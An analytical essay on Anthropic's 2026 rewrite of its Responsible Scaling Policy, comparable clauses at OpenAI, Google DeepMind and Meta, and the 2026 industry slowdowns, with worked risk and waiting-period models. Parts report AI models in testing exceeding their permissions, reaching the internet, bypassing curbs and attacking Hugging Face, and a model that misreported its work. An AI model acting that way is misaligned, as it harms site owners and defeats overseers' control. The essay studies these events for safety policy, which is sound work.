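Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for more tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which could have required a delay of months. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals were doing. Its promise to delay now depends on how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are.

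### The promise before 2026

Anthropic built the RSP on if-then commitments, like the rule on biological weapons that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model reached a given level of capability, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger.

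In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The company pledged to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". By "scaling", Anthropic meant making its systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The pledge therefore covered development as well as release, and a pause would last until the safeguards were ready.

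The promise was somewhat flexible. The 2025 version of the policy let Anthropic reduce the risk by other means if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, until they were ready. Anthropic also changed the requirements as they came due. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it exempted itself from protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that because few employees could steal a model, the exemption hardly affected the risk.

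Anthropic could also rewrite the whole policy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for the 2026 rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have taken the policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post replies that Anthropic could have made the commitment conditional from the start if it had meant that, and calls the change "massive".

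The commenter has the stronger argument. Anthropic had to rewrite its policy in public and put up with the headlines to escape the old pledge, but it can escape the new one just by concluding that it has lost its lead.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do from a more ambitious set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also promised to publish safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

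Under the old rule, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it, Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) also attributes the change to competition. The change came in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic did not give the dispute as a reason.

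An appendix to version 3.0 sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. The first promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and release to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

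A second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. It also promises to try to copy any much better safeguard that a competitor has adopted, if copying it would cost no more than it cost the competitor. It does not promise to delay while it does so.

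| Where rivals stand | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is close to a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or stops believing in its lead |
| Rivals are close, with strong evidence that all of them are careful | Delay until its precautions match theirs |
| At least one close rival is careless | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are | Its "best judgment" |

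The first promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, but it lapses if Anthropic merely stops believing it has one. Doubt about the lead therefore counts against delay in both cases. The appendix does not define a significant lead in months or in capability.

The second promise is hard to trigger when there are many rivals. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of proving that it was careful, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

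### Whether the promise applies yet

"Highly capable" refers to models that automate AI research, so the promises about delay do not cover every frontier model. In February Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and it has since revised the wording several times. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if automated research seems to have doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Merely keeping progress from slowing down would not count.

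Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress, so the first half of the lead condition may soon hold. The second half probably won't, because American rivals are usually only a few months away and Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that none of them would soon have a similar model. Anthropic could therefore reach the most dangerous threshold in its policy without being required to delay.

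Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated that it can pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification, on the grounds that the company had always been free to pause. In November it put off training its next model for six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. But this freedom doesn't help a rival decide whether to slow down too, because the rival cannot count on Anthropic to pause.

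### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

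In the post that accompanied the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The threshold for AI research raised a similar problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence.

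Some safeguards might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause indefinitely if it could not meet a requirement. It could have avoided this by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

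These are good reasons to doubt that the old policy would have held up the first time it was hard to follow, but they do not explain why the replacement should depend on a lead. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised a pause of fixed length at each threshold, which it could carry out even if the tests were ambiguous.

The obvious objection to a pledge that lapses when rivals are close is that people need it most then. Close rivals tempt a developer to neglect safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer with a narrow lead takes few precautions. A developer with a long lead has time to pause and might do so without a pledge.

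Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the policy on different grounds. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that since its first policy, Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current products. In her view, even a stronger pause pledge would not have addressed much of the problem.

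### What rivals do during a pause

Whether a lone pause helps depends on how it changes the other developers' behavior. Suppose a careful developer, A, has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it carries on and a 2% chance if it pauses to improve its safeguards. A careless developer, B, has an independent 20% chance.

| What happens | A's risk | B's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
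| Nobody pauses | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| A pauses and B carries on as before | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| A pauses and B becomes more dangerous | 2% | 25% | 26.5% |
| A pauses and B follows | 2% | 15% | 16.7% |

If B ignores the pause, the total risk still falls a little, because A's own model is safer. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the pause makes B more dangerous. This might happen because B wins A's customers and spends the money on going faster, or because A stops producing safety research that B would have used. With these numbers, the pause increases the total risk once B's risk rises above about 22.4%.

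If B will either follow or become more dangerous, as in the last two rows, the pause lowers expected risk when B's chance of following is above about 26%.

The example assumes that both developers will build dangerous models sooner or later. If the first to build them could protect the world from the second, losing first place to B would be much worse, and Anthropic's case for protecting its lead would be stronger. The belief that the first developer could do this also gives every developer a reason to hurry.

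There is little direct evidence about whether real rivals would follow a pause by Anthropic. They have copied its less demanding precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP, and that some companies later added filters for biological weapons like its own. But writing a policy demands far less of a company than stopping work. The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest thing to a test, but it was too short to show whether rivals would follow.

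Amodei thinks Anthropic's example influences other companies most when it leads, but he concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still influence others this way to some extent. Mowshowitz uses the concession against him, arguing that a company that can set an example from second place has less need to race for first. A developer that paused for a few months might lose only some of its influence.

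Amodei also objects to pausing for reasons unrelated to a lead over other companies. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, this promise is broader than any in the current RSP, since it does not depend on rivals. However, he does not specify a test for it or name anyone outside the company to apply one.

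Anthropic could find out more by announcing a short pause and extending it only if its rivals stopped too. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does something similar when it waits and watches the follower. Anthropic has promised to match rivals that are already careful, but it has not promised to pause first when a rival is close. It may address this later, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it is preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI research.

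### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

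OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's lead condition requires only that a rival be close. But OpenAI's safeguards must then stay more protective than the rival's, which is a low bar if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 10 on some scale and the rival's at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still meet it. Only its promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk would stop it from going that far.

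The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request. But a rival's weaker safeguards don't make OpenAI's own models easier to control, and they would not have made those models' attack on Hugging Face less harmful.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some precautions for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

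Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has no explicit clause of this kind, but its thresholds can have a similar effect. Meta pledged to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes if it could not reduce the risk enough. Once a rival's model enables the same catastrophe, Meta can argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

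OpenAI took the opposite approach to a rival's lead in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for precautions, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

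If everyone believed such a promise, coming second would be much less painful, and a safety-conscious leader could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

The trigger is very hard to apply. OpenAI would have to decide that the other project shared the right values, that it was careful enough, and that it was both close to AGI and closer than OpenAI. Each of these is open to dispute, starting with what counts as AGI. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 52% chance of success within two years and itself 55%, it would have no obligation, but a small change in either estimate could create one. OpenAI would also be judging a competitor's unreleased models, while its own staff and investors stood to lose a great deal if it conceded.

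Several developers might also be close to AGI at the same time, and the Charter gives no rule for choosing among them. Two leading companies that agreed to stop competing might face scrutiny from antitrust regulators.

The table sets this promise beside the others.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who judges | Can a rival's conduct release the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026: pause or delay | Models outgrow the required safeguards | Anthropic | Not automatically, but Anthropic had warned that it might revise the policy |
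| Anthropic, since February 2026: delay while in the lead | A highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival is close | Anthropic | Yes, by catching up |
| Anthropic, since February 2026: match careful rivals | Strong evidence that all close rivals are careful | Anthropic | Yes, one careless rival is enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards for dangerous models | High or Critical capability | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Partly, if the rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
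| Google DeepMind, February 2025: recommended precautions | Critical capability levels | Google DeepMind | Yes, if other developers do not adopt similar precautions |
| Meta, February 2025: stop development | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Meta | In effect, if the rival's model already enables it |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018: stop competing and assist | A careful project is close to AGI before OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI judges the rival careless or its values wrong |

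In every row, the company that made the promise decides whether it applies. Anthropic has added some checks. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that will elect most of the board's members. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer could publicly dispute Anthropic's account of the risk but cannot order a delay.

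## The slowdowns of 2026: what developers gave up and on what terms

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their best models, although no agreement required their rivals to do the same. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported that models being tested did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, and some had accessed the internet and intruded on websites, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

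### OpenAI's pauses and the missing Astra

OpenAI slowed down first. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

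The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced a wider pause. By 25 September it had said it would stop training and evaluating its most capable models and stop running them with tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls the pause brief, but it also reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. The pause could therefore have lasted as long as seven weeks.

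OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said in late September that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives no figure, and the damage is hard to see from outside. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. But a model released so soon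 after the pause was probably trained mostly before it, so any damage may appear only in later models.

### What Amodei meant by pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He wanted the industry to slow down partly because, he said, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

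He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can see in current models how training can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

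Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply was three words long and endorsed no particular policy. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, as Amodei had for Anthropic.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei had allowed for such releases by writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

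By that definition, Anthropic could release a new model every month and still be pacing if it tested each one thoroughly, so release dates don't reliably show whether it slowed down. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, provides better evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

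### Anthropic's terms

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

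Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

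Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety, alignment and security work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays".

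Anthropic had probably told investors about the pretraining delay already. Its prospectus of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, treats this as the same delay. The length and the security motive match, and a company planning to start in November would have been making such a decision in October. Amodei added better alignment as a second purpose. Neither description names the model, so Anthropic could have delayed pretraining twice, but Amodei would then have had a longer delay to announce.

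If the delay announced in November is the same one Anthropic listed among the risks to its business, Anthropic had accepted it before its share sale. In that case, the announcement was new to the public, but Anthropic gave up nothing more than it had already decided to.

### What six weeks are worth

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
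| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Less than eight weeks |
| October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, with GPT-6.2 released in November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

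Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei gives a range of six to twelve months for the lead over Chinese developers, and six weeks is 23% of the shorter lead and 12% of the longer one.

Starting training six weeks late may delay the finished model by less than the six weeks these percentages assume. Suppose pretraining would have taken 12 weeks from November, and Anthropic has 20% more computing power by January. The run would then take 10 weeks, and the model would be only four weeks late. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve customers in the meantime, which would be valuable because it has been renting extra capacity at high prices.

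At the pace METR estimated, though, six weeks of lost work costs Anthropic as much capability as twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

Anthropic may have given up more by holding back Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. But withholding a finished model mainly costs revenue, whereas postponing pretraining delays the next model.

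Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. The prospectus had disclosed a delay a month earlier.

Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its staff had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. All these releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show that a lone slowdown fails to persuade others. Rivals' behavior in early 2026 isn't evidence either way, since almost nobody knew then that Anthropic was holding Mythos back.

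Six weeks is also short compared with the one or two extra years Amodei wanted. It is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. Anthropic would have to repeat the delay many times to gain that much time by itself, and would lose its lead over American rivals after the second or third delay.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July had called for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

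Amodei proposes that evaluators from outside groups such as METR work inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine its training process as well as its finished models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

Evaluators limit what a developer can gain by racing in secret only if its rivals learn the evaluators' findings, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is a promising example because METR published it.

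Mowshowitz doubts that either company has fully kept its promise. He thinks it is good that they let evaluators in, but that they don't give them the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a difficult problem for the method, because evaluators most need to see the research that a company most wants to hide from competitors.

Tech Trenches makes a related complaint about the pretraining delay, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. An embedded evaluator could check both dates if Anthropic allowed it.

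### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to turn Anthropic's 14-day wait into a legal requirement that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The requirement would apply to new models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

The wait matters more as models get better at research. Suppose a new model would let a developer's researchers work g times as fast as they do with the old one, and the law makes them wait W days to use it. A developer that breaks the law then gains

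(g − 1)W

days of progress, measured at the old speed.

| Speedup from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 times | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The table also shows how much progress a developer loses by waiting while its rivals do not. Anthropic's voluntary wait sets it back less than three days per model if the speedup is 1.2. A 90-day wait with a speedup of 2 would set it back three months, about as much as a typical lead. No developer is likely to accept that loss unless its rivals wait too, which is a good argument for a law. But the same numbers show that developers would be most tempted to break the law when it mattered most, because waiting would then set them back furthest.

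A penalty could offset the temptation to break the rule. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pose unacceptable risks. If breaking the rule were worth $500 million to a developer, but a regulator that caught it would block a release worth $2 billion, cheating would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below 25%.

Catching a developer that broke a speed limit would be difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that from outside, a data center training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Amodei had cited the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for a speed limit, but those agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count.

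Inspectors inside the company could check records of who used the new model and for what, but they would still have to decide what counts as safety research. An engineer who uses a new model to make its successor follow instructions more reliably may make the successor both safer and more useful to customers. At present, Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research.

### A shared limit on capability

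On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. The model that began to solve open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about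 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

A shared limit reduces the reward for reaching it first. Suppose the leader reaches the limit three months before its rivals, and the industry reaches the safety milestone five months after the leader stops. The rivals arrive after three months, everyone waits two more, and the leader has lost its head start by the time anyone may continue. A developer that expects this has less reason to hurry toward the limit. Once everyone is waiting, however, a developer that secretly passes the limit gains a lead over all the others.

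Perplexity would make such cheating hard to detect, because developers' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose developer A's model divides a passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, for a total of 200. Developer B's model divides it into 200 longer tokens and scores 0.9 per token, for a total of 180. B's lower total means its model predicts the passage better, even though its score per token is worse.

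Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for differences in how models split text into tokens, but developers also test on different texts. OpenAI uses its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check its figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers the scores not directly comparable. An evaluator could give every model the same secret text, but a model trained mostly on similar material would still have an advantage.

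A developer could also obey the limit and still make its models more capable. Perplexity covers only pretraining, and later training in step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model without changing its score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

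Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and wants developers to use other measurements too. *Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, avoids some of these weaknesses. It suggested that developers coordinate pauses when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. But such tests can only find dangers that somebody has thought to look for, and Pachocki hopes perplexity will give warning of the others.

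OpenAI has not proposed a first limit. Altman and Brockman write that the criteria for passing it should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure but wants a law to set the limits, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

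### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have already made one joint agreement. They and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

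The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and the president's displeasure but would keep whatever lead it gained. If an auditor discovered the breach, the main sanction would be publicity.

The accord contains no real limit on speed, but it may be more useful as a starting point for one. Altman says the companies agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and best practices, and he thinks discussing perplexity could help.

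### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, says that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and then shut out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects that Anthropic is winning the race and that its chief executive should not decide how fast everyone else may go.

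Compliance costs could well favor large companies. If meeting the rules cost $200 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.25% of its annualized October revenue, while a new developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay 20%. Startups would avoid most of this cost if they built products on other companies' models instead of training their own frontier models.

The waiting period, however, would mainly burden the leader, because it would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A follower that merely caught up might not have to wait. Amodei also takes two positions that an incumbent seeking protection would normally oppose: that complying with the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter safety rules in most areas.

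The comparison between a coordinated slowdown and a cartel is hard to dismiss. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on a new model every three months. If they agree to train one every six months instead, each saves $2 billion a year and neither falls behind the other. They save the money whether or not they use the extra time for safety work, and customers wait longer for better models. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

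He accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and he has asked for an antitrust exemption. Because laws take time, he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An exemption would be easier to defend if a public agency set the limits, the limits expired once developers met the safety conditions, and companies still competed on price. Private talks among the leading companies about how quickly to release models would offer customers none of these protections.

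Mark Zuckerberg doubts that the industry needs to slow down together. In September he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay is evidence that a company can be careful without a common rule. But voluntary caution does not restrain companies that choose not to be careful, and the careful company still loses time.

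### Whether China would wait

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". If the second claim is right, a country that slows down while its rival continues could lose everything.

Amodei also wants to keep America ahead of China by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing the theft of models and stopping unauthorized distillation. He thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks it is even larger.

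How long the American lead would survive a waiting period depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose American developers each train two new frontier models a year and wait 90 days before using each one for research, while Chinese developers do not wait. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, the Americans lose 36 days of progress a year, and a six-month lead lasts about five years. If each makes research twice as fast, they lose 180 days a year, and the lead lasts about one year. This estimate is too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, since they would then slow down too. But it suggests that a long wait would require Chinese cooperation once AI speeds up research dramatically.

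The New Indian Express cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader in a two-player race pauses while the follower rushes to catch up. This pattern ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but restricting its chip supply does not end it. On this view, Amodei should put less effort into export controls and more into sharing evidence of the danger with Beijing. The two approaches may also conflict, because China is less likely to trust safety warnings from a country that is trying to hold it back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

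The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei suggests four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A ban on such weapons would slow neither country much, so neither would gain much of a lead by breaking it. A speed limit on AI research would tempt both to cheat, and each would need some way to see inside the other's data centers.
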